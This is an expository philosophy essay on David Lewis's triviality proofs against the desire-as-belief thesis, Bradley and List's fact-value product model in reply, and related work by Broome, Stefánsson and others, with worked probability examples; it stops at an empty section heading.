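# Bradley and List on David Lewis's Argument Against Desire as Belief

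## Lewis's argument that desire cannot be belief about the good

The desire-as-belief thesis holds that a rational person wants a thing exactly as strongly as they believe it to be good. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that moving to Leeds would be good wants the move to degree 0.9. The American philosopher David Lewis stated the thesis in 1988 to refute it, and in 1996 he published a second, simpler refutation. Many philosophers considered the matter closed. Richard Bradley and Christian List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reopened it by arguing that a restricted form of the thesis survives if one distinguishes propositions about facts from propositions about value. One of Lewis's premises is that learning that a thing is true leaves the desire for it unchanged. Bradley and List added that this premise loses its plausibility where the truth of the thing bears on whether it is good.

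Lewis's proof takes a few lines of probability theory, but it addresses a much older dispute over whether an opinion about what is good can ever motivate anyone to act.

### Humeans and anti-Humeans

David Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". In *Desire as belief II*, first published in 1996, Lewis (1999) took "passions" to cover all desires, including calm ones, and "reason" to mean the faculty that regulates belief. On that reading, Hume held what philosophers now call the Humean theory of motivation, the view that beliefs never move an agent to act without some desire. For example, someone who knows which tram goes to the library won't board it unless they want to go to the library or want something else the trip would bring.

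*Desire as belief* (Lewis 1988, reprinted in the same collection as Lewis 1999) opens with a case that looks bad for this view. A university department has to choose between two candidates for a job, Neiss and Meane. Neiss is an old friend of one voter, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but a slightly better philosopher. The voter reluctantly votes for Meane, believing that it would be good, all things considered, for Meane to get the job, so a belief about the good seems to have overridden a desire.

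Lewis replied that "there are desires and there are desires". Some are warm, as when the voter enjoys the thought of having Neiss down the corridor. Others are cold, such as the desire to hire the best available candidate, and no Humean ever claimed that only warm desires can move us.

This reply works, but it stretches the word "desire" to cover any state that moves a person, and anti-Humeans can use the word that way too. They can grant that a cold desire moved the voter, but suggest that this desire may be the belief that hiring Meane would be good, or may necessarily come with that belief. Christian Piller traces this move in Lewis's text in *Doing What Is Best*, and it is the position Lewis set out to refute. To test it, Lewis needed a theory of how rational beliefs and desires fit together and how they change, and he used an existing one from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey.

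### The rules for belief and desire

An agent's *credence* in a proposition A, written P(A), is how strongly the agent believes A, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone about to toss a coin they think is fair has credence 1/2 that it will land heads.

The *desirability* of A, written V(A), is a number that measures how strongly the agent wants A to be true. One can think of it as how welcome the news of A would be. For example, a family might give a sunny trip to the coast desirability 1 and a wet one 0.2.

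The *averaging rule* ties the two together. The desirability of a proposition is the average of the desirabilities of the ways it could be true, each weighted by its credence given that proposition. In symbols, where E₁, E₂ and so on are mutually exclusive possibilities that between them cover everything:

V(A) = V(A & E₁) P(E₁|A) + V(A & E₂) P(E₂|A) + …

If the family thinks sun is three times as likely as rain on a trip to the coast, then the trip has desirability 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

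*Conditionalization* is the standard rule for learning. After learning E, the agent's new credence in A is their old credence in A given E, which is P(A & E) divided by P(E). A gambler who learns that a fair die has landed on an even number raises their credence in a six from 1/6 to 1/3.

Both Humeans and their opponents can accept all of this. Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that the rules let an agent combine any beliefs about the good with any desires. An anti-Humean therefore has to add a further constraint.

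### The thesis

What Lewis added on the anti-Humean's behalf was a function, the "halo" function, that takes each proposition A to another proposition A°, the proposition that A is good. The desire-as-belief thesis is then an equation that holds for every A and every rational agent:

V(A) = P(A°)

Credences lie between 0 and 1, so desirabilities must too. This is less restrictive than it seems, because the zero and unit of the desirability scale are arbitrary. For simplicity, goodness in the equation is also all or nothing, and only the belief in it comes in degrees.

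Lewis fixes the halo function once, before letting the agent's credences vary. If one could instead choose A° afterwards to suit each agent, the thesis would be nearly empty. For an agent who desires A to degree 1/2, A° could be the proposition that a certain fair coin lands heads, since the agent's credence in it is also 1/2. Lewis thought anti-Humeans should not count this as a success, because nothing about a proposition chosen this way would make it the proposition that A is *good*.

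### The 1996 proof

The proof needs one more condition, *invariance*, which holds when learning that A is true does not change how desirable the agent finds A. Let V_A and P_A be the agent's desirabilities and credences after learning A. Invariance is then the equation V_A(A) = V(A).

This follows almost immediately from the averaging rule, though it can sound odd. The weights in the rule are credences *given A*, and learning A doesn't change them. When the family decides on the coast, and so becomes certain of going, they still think sun is three times as likely as rain if they go, so the trip's average value is still 0.8. Williams (2010) derives this in one line in *Counterfactual desire as belief*. The derivation requires only that the agent's values for complete possible worlds, which are possibilities specified in every relevant detail, stay fixed as the credences change.

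Now suppose that an agent satisfies the desire-as-belief thesis today, and will still satisfy it after learning A. If the thesis is a requirement of rationality it can hardly lapse whenever somebody finds something out. Then:

P(A°) = V(A) = V_A(A) = P_A(A°) = P(A°|A)

From left to right, the equalities follow from the thesis applied before learning A, invariance, the thesis applied after learning A, and conditionalization. Together they imply *independence*, P(A°|A) = P(A°), which means learning that A is true never changes the credence that A is good.

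Independence is already implausible. Piller observes that it implies nothing could be evidence for its own goodness, and he gives a counterexample. John comes to the party only if he is in a good mood, and if he is in a good mood, the party will go well. So his coming is evidence that his coming is good.

An anti-Humean might reply that rational agents don't have credences like that. Lewis therefore also showed that an agent who starts out satisfying independence cannot keep satisfying it. Suppose an agent is undecided about whether Meane will get the job (A) and whether it would be good if Meane did (A°), and spreads credence evenly over the four combinations. The agent then learns from a reliable colleague only that either Meane has got the job or it would be good if Meane did (A or A°). Conditionalization removes the combination in which both are false and scales up the agent's credences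 in the other three.

| | Before | After learning "A or A°" |
|---|---|---|
| A true, and good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A true, not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A false, but would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A false, and would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| Credence in A° | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Credence in A° given A | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The credence that A is good has gone up to 2/3, but A is still good in half of the cases where A is true. So Independence, which held before the colleague spoke, now fails.

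The same example also shows directly, without using independence, that the thesis fails. The agent began with V(A) = P(A°) = 1/2. The colleague's remark ruled out no case in which A is true, so by the averaging rule V(A) is still 1/2. But P(A°) is now 2/3, so the agent has become more confident that hiring Meane would be good without wanting it any more than before.

"A or A°" is a contrived thing to learn, but the argument doesn't depend on that choice. Bradley and List restate it using "not both A and A°" instead. If each of the four combinations of A and A° again starts with a credence of 1/4, learning this lowers P(A°) to 1/3 and P(A°|A) to zero. Loosening the equation doesn't help much either. Hájek and Pettit note that the gap between the two credences can be large and can go in either direction, so a thesis that desire only nearly equals belief in goodness, or is proportional to it,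 also fails.

Bradley and List quote Lewis's verdict that the thesis "collapses into contradiction", except in "trivial cases", where the agent is already certain whether A is true or certain whether it is good. If the agent is certain that A is true, credence given A is the same as credence, so the two sides of the independence equation are always equal. If the agent is certain that A is good, or certain that it isn't, conditionalizing cannot move P(A°) from 1 or 0. The proof applies only if the agent has some credence in each of the four combinations of A or not-A with A° or not-A°. Williams remarks that if the thesis holds only for agents who have ruled one of these out, "surely the game is already up".

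Williams, however, does not think the proof is conclusive. It assumes that a rational agent could learn any proposition with positive credence, as their only new information, by conditionalization. One can accept that we should learn by conditionalization and still doubt that a person could learn only "A or A°".

### The 1988 proof

Lewis's first proof is harder, and he came to think it needlessly complicated. It uses Jeffrey's more general learning rule, which covers experiences that change the credence in E without making E certain. As that credence changes, P(A°) varies linearly with it, while V(A) varies as a ratio of two linear functions, because V(A) is an average with the credence in A in the denominator. The two can stay equal only if the change leaves either the credence in A or the desire for A unchanged. The same reasoning covers degrees of goodness, where the agent's desire for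 A has to equal the sum of each possible degree of goodness times the credence that A is good to that degree.

So an agent who obeyed the thesis could never learn anything that changed both how likely they thought A and how much they wanted it, yet people constantly learn such things. Lewis's example, which Piller quotes, borrows two characters from *The Pirates of Penzance*. Frederic knows that Stanley has often escaped the pirates' anger by claiming to be an orphan, and now discovers that Stanley is not an orphan. He thinks the pirates will soon find out too, so he considers it more likely that they will be angry. Because he is moralistic and thinks Stanley deserves their anger, he also wants them to be angry more than he did before.

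### Lewis's defence of invariance

Lewis's argument depends heavily on Invariance, which raises an obvious worry. Learning A might change the agent's mind about what is good. The agent might then value the various ways A could come true differently, which would change the average.

Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, quote Lewis's answer at length. He agreed that this could happen if the ways A could come true were specific only about plain facts. But he meant them to be specific in every respect that bears on their value, including what is good. Each possibility therefore comes with its own standard of goodness, and the agent doesn't need to consult their own opinion about the good to value it: "We just follow the built-in hypothesis."

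Lewis's example is a case in which pain is the sole good and everyone is about to be in excruciating, everlasting pain. He says that he has to call this case good, and that he values it highly. His actual opinion is that pain is no good at all, so he gives the case almost no credence, but that opinion does not lower the value he puts on the case taken on its own terms. If that is right, learning can change which possibilities an agent takes seriously but never the value the agent assigns to any of them, and invariance follows.

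The answer assumes that a complete possibility can include a verdict on its own goodness, and that a rational agent would follow that verdict however repellent it was. Bradley and Stefánsson reject the first assumption. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, shows that the derivation of invariance works if the values of complete worlds stay fixed. It fails if one follows Jeffrey in giving every tautology desirability zero and reapplies that convention after each thing learned, because A's desirability then becomes zero once A is learned. Schwarz regards this as a choice of scale, like that between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which is a reason not to rest a refutation of Lewis on it alone.

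### What the proof threatens

Faced with a clash between the thesis and conditionalization, Lewis gave up the thesis. Campbell (2017) calls this preference reasonable in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, though he rejects the proof on other grounds. This seems right, because otherwise an agent could keep desire in line with belief only by declining to learn in the ordinary way.

Lewis set out only to defend Humeanism "against one sort of opponent", who holds that believing a thing good and desiring it necessarily go together, and in equal measure. He did not refute a stronger rival view, which he called "desire by necessity". In 1996 he also explained what he thought was at stake. If there were propositions that no one could believe without a matching desire, presumably some of them would be true, and he thought those would deserve to be called objective truths about ethics.

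Graham Oddie, a philosopher who defends the reality of value, wrote in a 1994 paper that Lewis's result, if sound, comes "as close to being a reductio of realism about value as any argument could". Bradley and Stefánsson explain why. If there are facts about what is good and people can have beliefs about them, an ideal agent would surely be in harmony, wanting things exactly as much as they believed them good. But if Lewis is right, an agent cannot stay in harmony through ordinary learning, so the ideal agent must be either inharmonious or irrational. Oddie argued that the proof is unsound. Hájek and Pettit accept the proof but think the worry is exaggerated, because some views that deserve to be called realism escape it.

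If Lewis's argument is a problem for realists, it should be a problem for many others too. The algebra doesn't depend on what A° means. A° could be the proposition that A is objectively good, that A is good for the agent, or that A would satisfy the agent's own considered desires, and the four quarters would come out the same. An egoist who tries to want things exactly to the degree that they believe them to be in their own interest runs into the same contradiction, and so does a reflective Humean who tries to want whatever they believe would best serve their desires. Piller concluded that an argument able to refute every plausible theory of practical reason at once must contain a mistake.

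## Bradley and List's reply: separating facts from values

If Piller is right that Lewis's argument contains a mistake, the mistake may lie in the range of propositions it covers. In Lewis's proof, A can be any proposition, and so can what the agent learns, including "it will rain", "rain would be good" and "it will rain or rain would be good". Bradley and List think this is too permissive. They apply the thesis only to propositions about facts, let the agent learn only facts, and show that Lewis's contradiction no longer follows.

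Bradley and List start from Lewis's own observation that, given the thesis, invariance and independence imply each other. If an agent satisfies the thesis both before and after learning A, then V(A) = P(A°) and V_A(A) = P(A°|A). Invariance means that the two left-hand sides are equal, and independence means that the two right-hand sides are equal, so an agent who satisfies the thesis satisfies either both conditions or neither. The dispute is then about whether a rational agent must at some point see a correlation between A's being true and A's being good. Bradley and List need credences that start out free of such correlations and stay free of them as the agent learns. Finding agents who see none today isn't enough, because the voter who was undecided about Meane also saw none until the colleague spoke.

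### Worlds as pairs

Each possible world in Bradley and List's model consists of a factual state, which settles all the physical facts, and an evaluative state, which settles what is good or what ought to be done. Any factual state can be combined with any evaluative state. A proposition is purely factual if it rules out only factual states, as "it will rain" does, and purely evaluative if it rules out only evaluative ones.

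We can picture an evaluative state as a complete moral theory, written as a table that labels every factual state "good" or "not good". A° is then a claim about which table is right, not about facts such as the weather.

Many philosophers will object to the free pairing of facts with values because they hold that the facts settle the values, so two physically identical worlds can't differ in what is good. On that view most of the pairs are impossible. Bradley and List answer that the worlds in a theory of rational belief stand for what the agent cannot rule out, and we generally do not know the correct moral theory. Someone might know everything about how a hen lives in a battery cage and still wonder whether it is wrong to keep her there. This seems a good answer, since people can also be unsure of the result of a long multiplication, even though it couldn't have been different.

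The model's main condition is *decomposability*. The agent's credence in a world must equal their credence in its factual state times their credence in its evaluative state, just as the chance of a double six is the chance of a six on one die times the chance of a six on the other.

Suppose an agent has credence 0.3 that it will rain, 0.7 that it will stay dry, and 0.6 that rain is good. Decomposability fixes the rest:

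| | At the start | After learning "it rains" | After learning "it rains or rain is good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, and rain is good | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Rain, and rain is not good | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Dry, and rain would be good | 0.42 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Dry, and rain would not be good | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Credence that rain is good | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| The same credence, given rain | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

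The thesis implies that the agent wants rain to degree 0.6. Learning that it is raining leaves both the credence and the desire at 0.6, so the thesis, invariance and independence all hold.

When an agent with decomposable credences learns a purely factual proposition E, conditionalization divides the credence in each surviving world by P(E). This division can be applied to the factual half of the product alone, leaving the evaluative half unchanged, so the new credences are still decomposable. Unlike Lewis's voter, who lost independence after one remark, an agent in this model keeps it after learning any number of purely factual propositions, such as weather reports.

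### Why the agent may learn only facts

The last column of the table shows how independence fails otherwise. Learning "it rains or rain is good" raises the credence that rain is good to 0.83, but the credence that rain is good given that it rains stays at 0.6. Bradley and List point out that such propositions have implications for both facts and values. An agent who accepts this one must conclude that rain would have been good if the day turns out dry. This proposition links whether it rains to whether rain is good, so the agent can be expected to see a correlation between them after learning it.

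The same problem arises in a later proof. In *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, Russell and Hawthorne (2015) show that the thesis requires A° to be independent of "A or B" for any B. A decomposable agent can meet this requirement when B is factual. For example, "rain or snow" is purely factual, so learning it can't affect the agent's credence that rain is good. The absurdity appears when B is A° itself. "Rain is good" entails "it rains or rain is good", so the two can be independent only if the agent was already certain of the latter. That agent must believe that if rain isn't good, it will certainly rain. Russell and Hawthorne call the general result, that whatever is not good must be the case, the Pessimistic Conclusion.

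So restricting the agent to factual learning removes the step that Lewis needs. The restriction is slightly tighter than necessary, because learning a purely evaluative proposition would also leave the credences decomposable. Only mixed news can prevent that. But Bradley and List don't argue that nobody could receive mixed news, and the colleague who says "either Meane has got the job or it would be good if he did" is odd but not impossible. They have a separate reply for such cases.

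### When facts and values are correlated

Suppose an agent does see a correlation between A and A°. Bradley and List agree that the thesis and invariance then conflict, but they reject invariance. If A's truth is evidence that A is good, we should expect the agent to evaluate A differently after learning that A is true. They conclude that Lewis's argument is "valid only in cases in which it is unsound". They use "valid" loosely here, since an argument's validity doesn't vary from agent to agent. They mean that the contradiction follows only for agents who see such correlations, and that no one should grant invariance for those agents.

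Lewis had defended invariance by saying that each complete possibility has a standard of goodness built into it, which the agent follows. Bradley and List accept that a full standard of value fixes how we evaluate the facts, but they doubt that our evaluation of the standard stays fixed. They use the decathlon to explain why. The facts are an athlete's times and heights, and the evaluative part is the relation between those performances and how good the athlete is. An athlete who is poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump will prefer worlds in which that relation favours high jumpers. If the same athlete learns that they will sprint well, they may prefer worlds in which it favours sprinters.

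The example doesn't seem to count against invariance, though athletes may well think like this. Suppose an athlete assigns value 1 to any world in which the standard suits their strengths and 0 to any other, and is 90 per cent sure, whatever the standard is, that they will jump better than they sprint. A standard that favours jumpers then has desirability 0.9. When the athlete learns that they will sprint better, its desirability drops to 0, but the value of each complete world stays the same and only the probabilities change. Invariance is also only about how learning A affects the desire for *A*. If the athlete learns that the standard favours jumpers, the desirability of its doing so stays at 0.9, as invariance requires.

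There is a general reason for this. Invariance follows from the averaging rule as long as the values of complete worlds stay fixed, so anyone who gives it up has to give up one of those as well. When Bradley and List write that our "evaluation" of A may change, this is plainly true of the credence that A is good. It is less clear that it is true of desirability, because the averaging rule already takes account of whatever A's truth would be evidence for. In Piller's party example, a host who hopes John will come has already allowed for the good mood that would bring him. When John turns up, the host becomes more confident that his coming is good, but not because the host had undervalued it before. (Bradley later rejected invariance outright, for different reasons.)

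Bradley and List sum up the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true:

- The desire for A always equals the credence that A is good. Humeans reject this.
- Learning that A is true never changes the desire for A. Desire-as-belief theorists who think facts and values can be correlated reject this.
- A and A° are sometimes correlated, either at the start or after some admissible piece of learning. Desire-as-belief theorists who adopt the product model reject this.

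Bradley and List don't find the inconsistency worrying, because they think nobody would plausibly hold all three claims. A Humean could fairly reply that some of the claims require more revision to give up than others. Giving up the match between desire and belief leaves decision theory unchanged, whereas giving up invariance means changing either the averaging rule or the values of worlds, and denying all correlations limits what people can learn.

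### A clash with the averaging rule

The product model has a further difficulty, unrelated to mixed news. Bradley and List define the desirability V(A) of a factual proposition A as P(A°), but they do not check that desirabilities defined this way obey the averaging rule. A short calculation from the definitions shows that, if the thesis covers every factual proposition, these desirabilities can't keep obeying the rule once the agent starts to learn.

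Suppose that tomorrow's weather is the only fact that matters, and that it will bring snow (a), hail (b) or neither (c). A skier gives each a credence of 1/3. The skier is 90 per cent sure that snow would be good and 10 per cent sure that hail would be, so P(a°) = 0.9 and P(b°) = 0.1. By the thesis, V(a) = 0.9 and V(b) = 0.1, and the averaging rule then gives

V(a or b) = 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

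If the thesis also covers "a or b", the skier's credence that snow-or-hail is good must be 0.5.

Now the forecast rules out hail. This news is purely factual, so the skier is still 90 per cent sure that snow would be good. But snow is now the only way for "snow or hail" to come true, so the desirability of "snow or hail" rises to 0.9. Schwarz derives a general rule that gives the same result. If the values of worlds stay fixed, the desirability of A after learning B is the old desirability of A & B. The credence that snow-or-hail is good should therefore rise to 0.9 too. But if that proposition is purely evaluative, no forecast can change the credence in it, which stays at 0.5.

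Bradley and List allow that for some factual propositions A° may be partly factual. They would then no longer claim invariance or independence for those propositions, but this doesn't save the thesis. Let X be the proposition that snow-or-hail is good, whatever its content. The skier's credence in X has to be 0.5 before the forecast and 0.9 after it. The skier's credence in "no hail" was 2/3, so by conditionalization the earlier credence in "X and no hail" must have been 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. But that credence can't be higher than the earlier credence in X alone, so no fixed proposition can have both of the credences the thesis requires here.

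The desire for "snow or hail" depends on how likely snow is *relative to* hail, and a credence in a single fixed proposition can't reflect that ratio. Hájek and Pettit describe the same mismatch in Lewis's 1988 proof. Campbell generalizes the point by deriving from the thesis and the averaging rule that P(A°) must equal the credence, given A, that a good state of affairs obtains. Campbell thinks this rescues the thesis by showing that A° is a disguised conditional. It doesn't help the product model, in which A° was supposed to be purely about value.

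Giving up invariance wouldn't help either, because the calculation never uses it. In the later paper *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson describe the 2009 framework as one in which V obeys Jeffrey's rules, invariance isn't assumed, and we can require V(A) = P(A°) for any factual proposition A. But the skier, whose credences are decomposable, can't keep meeting this requirement after hearing the forecast unless the content of A° changes.

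### The version in the footnote

Bradley and List offer a way out in a footnote. They write that the "least objectionable version" of the thesis covers only maximally specific factual propositions, those that describe a complete factual state. For other propositions, desire may not match the belief in goodness.

This removes the clash. The thesis still applies to snow, hail and neither, the complete factual states of the skier's small world. The desire for "snow or hail" comes from the averaging rule. It rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when the forecast arrives, and it need not match the skier's credence in any proposition about how good "snow or hail" is.

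All the agent's other desires about facts then follow from their credences. If f stands for each complete factual state in which A is true, then

V(A) = the sum, over all such f, of P(f|A) × P(f°).

The first factor is an opinion about the facts, and the second is an opinion about value. Learning A changes neither, so invariance holds for every factual proposition, not just the complete ones.

To check that this version is consistent, we can also assign each complete world a fixed value of 1 if its evaluative state counts its factual state as good, and 0 if not. By the averaging rule, V(f) is then the credence in f° given f, which equals P(f°) by decomposability. So the averaging rule, conditionalization, invariance and the restricted thesis are all true together for an agent who may be unsure about both the facts and their value, and who is not one of Lewis's trivial cases.

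However, the restriction excludes beliefs like that of the voter in Lewis's story, who believed that it would be good for Meane to get the job. A belief about a complete factual state would have to specify the position of every raindrop as well as the result of the vote, and nobody has opinions that detailed. Williams raises this worry about a similar proposal by the philosopher John Broome. If only judgements about complete outcomes have to motivate, the formal problem goes away, but it is natural to want more, such as an account of how the belief that giving this money to charity is good can move someone to give it. In the footnote's version, the voter's desire to see Meane hired still depends on beliefs about value, but it need not match the belief the voter would report.

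### Do facts ever bear on values?

Decomposability implies that learning a fact never changes anyone's mind about what is good. Stated like that, it sounds absurd, because a farmer who learns of a drought surely becomes more confident that rain would be good.

The footnote also helps here, because a complete factual state settles whether there is a drought, which "It rains" leaves open. The farmer may already have had settled opinions about rain in a drought and rain in a flood, and the news about the drought only shifts credence from the flood to the drought. The farmer then wants rain more, but their evaluation of each complete state doesn't change. The same is true of John's good mood, which is also one of the facts. Many everyday cases in which facts seem to bear on values probably have this structure.

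But suppose someone discovers that the people whose judgement they most respect have all come, after long thought, to believe that eating meat is wrong. Or suppose they discover that they would have held the opposite moral view if they had grown up next door. These are facts about what people think and why, and most of us would take them into account in deciding what is good. A decomposable agent can't do this, and if they learn only facts, they will keep their initial opinions about value for life.

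Lewis's voter example illustrates the problem. The model does not allow the voter to learn the mixed proposition "A or A°" from the reliable colleague. If the voter instead learns only the plain fact that the colleague said this, decomposability prevents that fact from affecting the voter's opinion of what would be good, however reliable the colleague is.

Williams's doubt that a person could learn only "A or A°" helps Bradley and List, who need a reason to exclude mixed news. But Williams also finds it unclear that we can get "'pure' information about factual matters" while our views about what is good, all things considered, stay unchanged. If we can't, the factual learning that Bradley and List allow is also an idealization. Williams regards how an agent should update on apparently factual information as an open problem.

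Bradley and List say that the construction is well defined, and that this is enough to refute Lewis's claim about trivial cases. They do not claim that one can always separate facts from values. Their reply is fair, but Lewis's target was a thesis about *every* rational agent. The product model does not cover someone who takes moral advice seriously, yet such a person looks at least as rational as someone who can't be moved by it. For that person Bradley and List have to deny invariance instead, and the decathlon example gives little support for that.

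## Which links between desire and belief about the good survive

For people who let facts change their moral opinions, Bradley and List can keep the desire-as-belief thesis only by giving up invariance. In a later paper, Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson gave up invariance for everyone. Their argument starts from what decision theorists usually take desirability to measure and doesn't depend on moral evidence. If their argument is right, Lewis's 1996 proof has a false premise.

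### Invariance and the zero of the scale

Stefánsson (2014), in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, had already argued that invariance fails on the most common readings of desirability, though Jeffrey and the decision theorist James Joyce both accepted a claim that implies invariance. On one reading, desirability is how welcome a piece of news would be. In an example from *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, people who are almost certain to survive the day get little pleasure from hearing that they will. On another reading, desirability is how much someone would give up to make something true, and people would give up nothing for what they already have.

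Jeffrey's convention of giving every tautology desirability zero fits the first reading, since "it will rain or it won't" is never news. Suppose surviving the day is worth 10 units more than dying. If the agent thinks the two equally likely, survival has desirability 5 and death −5, because their average, weighted by credence, must be zero. At a credence of 0.99 in survival, the figures are 0.1 and −9.9. Once the agent is certain of surviving, they are 0 and −10. Learning that something is true always brings its desirability to zero, so invariance fails.

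But the gap between living and dying is 10 throughout, so the agent prefers living by as much as before, and only the zero of the scale has moved. Bradley and Stefánsson rely on this when they reassure believers in objective value that the ranking of worlds from better to worse stays the same. If the zero is held fixed, the values of complete worlds are fixed too, and Williams's one-line derivation of invariance works.

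Moving the zero doesn't make Lewis's thesis tenable. After the agent learns A, the thesis requires V_A(A) = P(A°|A), and on Jeffrey's scale the left-hand side is the same number for every A. This is worse than independence, because someone who learns that a war has begun would have to be exactly as confident that this is good as someone who learns that a war has ended. The only way to avoid this result is to let the content of "A is good" change as the agent learns, as Bradley and Stefánsson go on to do.

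It also doesn't give Bradley and List what they wanted. They expected the desire for A to change when A's truth is evidence that A is good, but on Jeffrey's scale the desirability of John's coming to the party drops to zero when he turns up. For it to rise with the host's credence that his coming is good, the host would have to value some complete worlds more highly than before, relative to others. John Collins, in *Supposition and Choice*, follows Jeffrey in separating changes in expected value that come from credences ("doxastic") from those that come from the values of worlds ("valuational"). Bradley and List need a valuational change. People do undergo such changes, but it would be strange if new information alone required one.

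Bradley and Stefánsson also attack Lewis's defence of invariance, in which every complete possibility includes its own standard of goodness. A possibility in which pain is good includes the fact that pain is good, so its standard must determine whether that fact is good, whether it is good that the fact is good, and so on. The possibility therefore has to include a proposition about its own goodness. Bradley and Stefánsson call such propositions self-evaluative and doubt that anti-Humeans must believe in them. One can think there is a fact about whether rain would be good without thinking there is a further fact about whether it would be good for rain to be good.

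They use the 2009 model to show that the thesis does not require such propositions. In that model, every factual proposition has a halo proposition, but no halo proposition has one of its own.

The model allows invariance but doesn't force it. Invariance holds without any self-evaluative propositions if each world keeps a fixed value, which is 1 if its facts are good according to its evaluative state and 0 if they aren't. So the objection damages Lewis's explanation of why the values of worlds are fixed, but they may still be fixed.

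Changing the decision theory is another way to lose invariance. Causal decision theory weights outcomes by what an act would bring about, whereas Jeffrey's theory weights them by what the act is evidence for. Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek proposed measuring desire causally, which blocks Lewis's proof as it stands. Williams rebuilds the proof for two of the main formulations of causal decision theory. The rebuilt proof doesn't apply to a third, based on counterfactual conditionals, but that formulation can recommend terrible choices. Suppose you get two sweets instead of one for playing a devil's game, but you go to hell if a long series of coin tosses all land heads. On some theories of counterfactuals, you can be certain that they wouldn't all land heads, so this formulation gives the risk no weight and implies that you should play.

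### Degrees of goodness

Bradley and Stefánsson then give a counterexample to the thesis that doesn't use invariance. Ann and Bob, two friends you care about equally, fall overboard and will drown without help. You are almost certain, say with credence 0.99, that Ann's survival would be good. By the thesis, you want her to survive to degree 0.99. But you find it about twice as desirable that both survive, which would require a desirability of about 1.98. The thesis doesn't allow this, because it equates desirability with a credence, and no credence can be higher than 1.

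The thesis puts what is certainly good at 1 and what is certainly not good at 0, so the zero of the scale is not arbitrary and "twice as desirable" has a definite meaning. If it is certainly bad for both to drown, that outcome is at 0. Wanting both to survive twice as much as you want Ann to survive then means being indifferent between Ann's survival for certain and a coin toss that saves both on heads and neither on tails, as plenty of reasonable people would be.

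A defender of the thesis could say that your credence in the goodness of Ann's survival should be below 1/2. But with six friends in the water, it would have to be no higher than 1/6, which is absurd. The defender could instead say that the second rescue adds little. If you were 90 per cent sure that saving Ann would be good and 95 per cent sure that saving both would be good, saving both would be only about 5 per cent more desirable. But most of us would still go to great lengths to save Bob after saving Ann.

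Lewis could treat all-or-nothing goodness as a simplification because his 1988 proof also covers degrees of goodness. Someone defending the thesis has less freedom to simplify. Bradley and List rescued the two-valued version, so the example of the two friends counts against them too, even if the thesis covers only complete factual states. We have a fairly good idea of how good it is for one friend to live and the other to drown. It is better than losing both and worse than losing neither. But on a two-valued scale, this outcome can have desirability 1/2 only if we are completely unsure whether it is good.

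An easy way to repair the product model is to let each evaluative state give every factual state a number instead of the label "good" or "not good". The desire for a complete factual state is then its expected goodness, and learning facts doesn't change that expectation if the agent's credences are decomposable.

This is a special case of something older. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person desires a thing to the degree of goodness they expect if it is true. Let Gᵢ be the proposition that the world is good to degree i. The desire-as-expectation thesis is then

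V(A) = the sum, over all degrees i, of i × P(Gᵢ|A).

Suppose it is good to degree 1 if both friends live, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. If launching the lifeboat gives a 60 per cent chance that both live, a 30 per cent chance that only one does and a 10 per cent chance that neither does, your desire to launch it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.75. The calculation can include doubts about value in the same way. If you can't decide whether the survival of only one friend is good to degree 0.4 or 0.6, you divide the 30 per cent between those two degrees.

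Broome's thesis also covers a person who takes moral advice, because it doesn't require opinions about facts to be independent of opinions about value. When a trusted colleague says that hiring Meane would be good, the voter gives more credence to worlds in which it is good, and so has a stronger desire to hire Meane. Both sides of the equation change together because, as Bradley and Stefánsson show, the thesis is just the averaging rule rewritten for an agent who values each complete world by its goodness.

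The thesis's only substantive assumption is that a rational agent values complete worlds by how good they are. Broome thought Humeans and anti-Humeans alike should accept this. But the thesis can't settle their disagreement about what makes a world good. Humeans think this ultimately depends on people's desires, and anti-Humeans don't.

On Jeffrey's moving scale, however, even Broome's equation breaks. When the agent learns A, V(A) goes to zero while each P(Gᵢ|A) stays as it was. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore let the levels of goodness move as well. In their amended thesis, Gᵢ(V) stands for whichever worlds *currently* have desirability i for the agent:

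V(A) = the sum, over all degrees i, of i × P(Gᵢ(V)|A).

In the example of surviving the day, the worlds where you live are at level 5 when you think you are equally likely to live or die, and at level 0 once you are sure you will live.

Bradley and List's example is someone who thinks a Liberal Democrat government would be very bad, hears the party's leader set out its policies, and comes to think better of the prospect. This example doesn't seem to require the levels to move. The speech raises the listener's credence in the better ways the party might govern, so the average goes up, but each possible government is as good as it was before. If the zero stays fixed, Broome's original equation handles the case. Also, because the agent's own desirabilities define the levels, anyone who follows the averaging rule satisfies the amended equation, even someone who wants nothing except other people's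 pain.

Expectation theses face a negative result too. In *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) proved that Broome's thesis and three further conditions, all of which Nissan-Rozen considers reasonable, can hold together only in trivial cases. The thesis alone is consistent with both the averaging rule and conditionalization, so the triviality must come from what the further conditions add.

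Let Aᵢ be the proposition that A is good to degree i. It concerns A alone, whereas Gᵢ concerns the whole world. Requiring P(Aᵢ) to equal P(Gᵢ|A) causes trouble if Aᵢ has a fixed content. The probability that Ann's survival is good to some degree would then have to equal the probability that the world is that good if she survives. But learning can change the first probability without changing the second, just as the colleague's remark changed P(A°) but not P(A°|A). Broome warned against equating them for this reason. Bradley and Stefánsson can equate them only because they let the content of Aᵢ shift.

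### Whether "good" has one content

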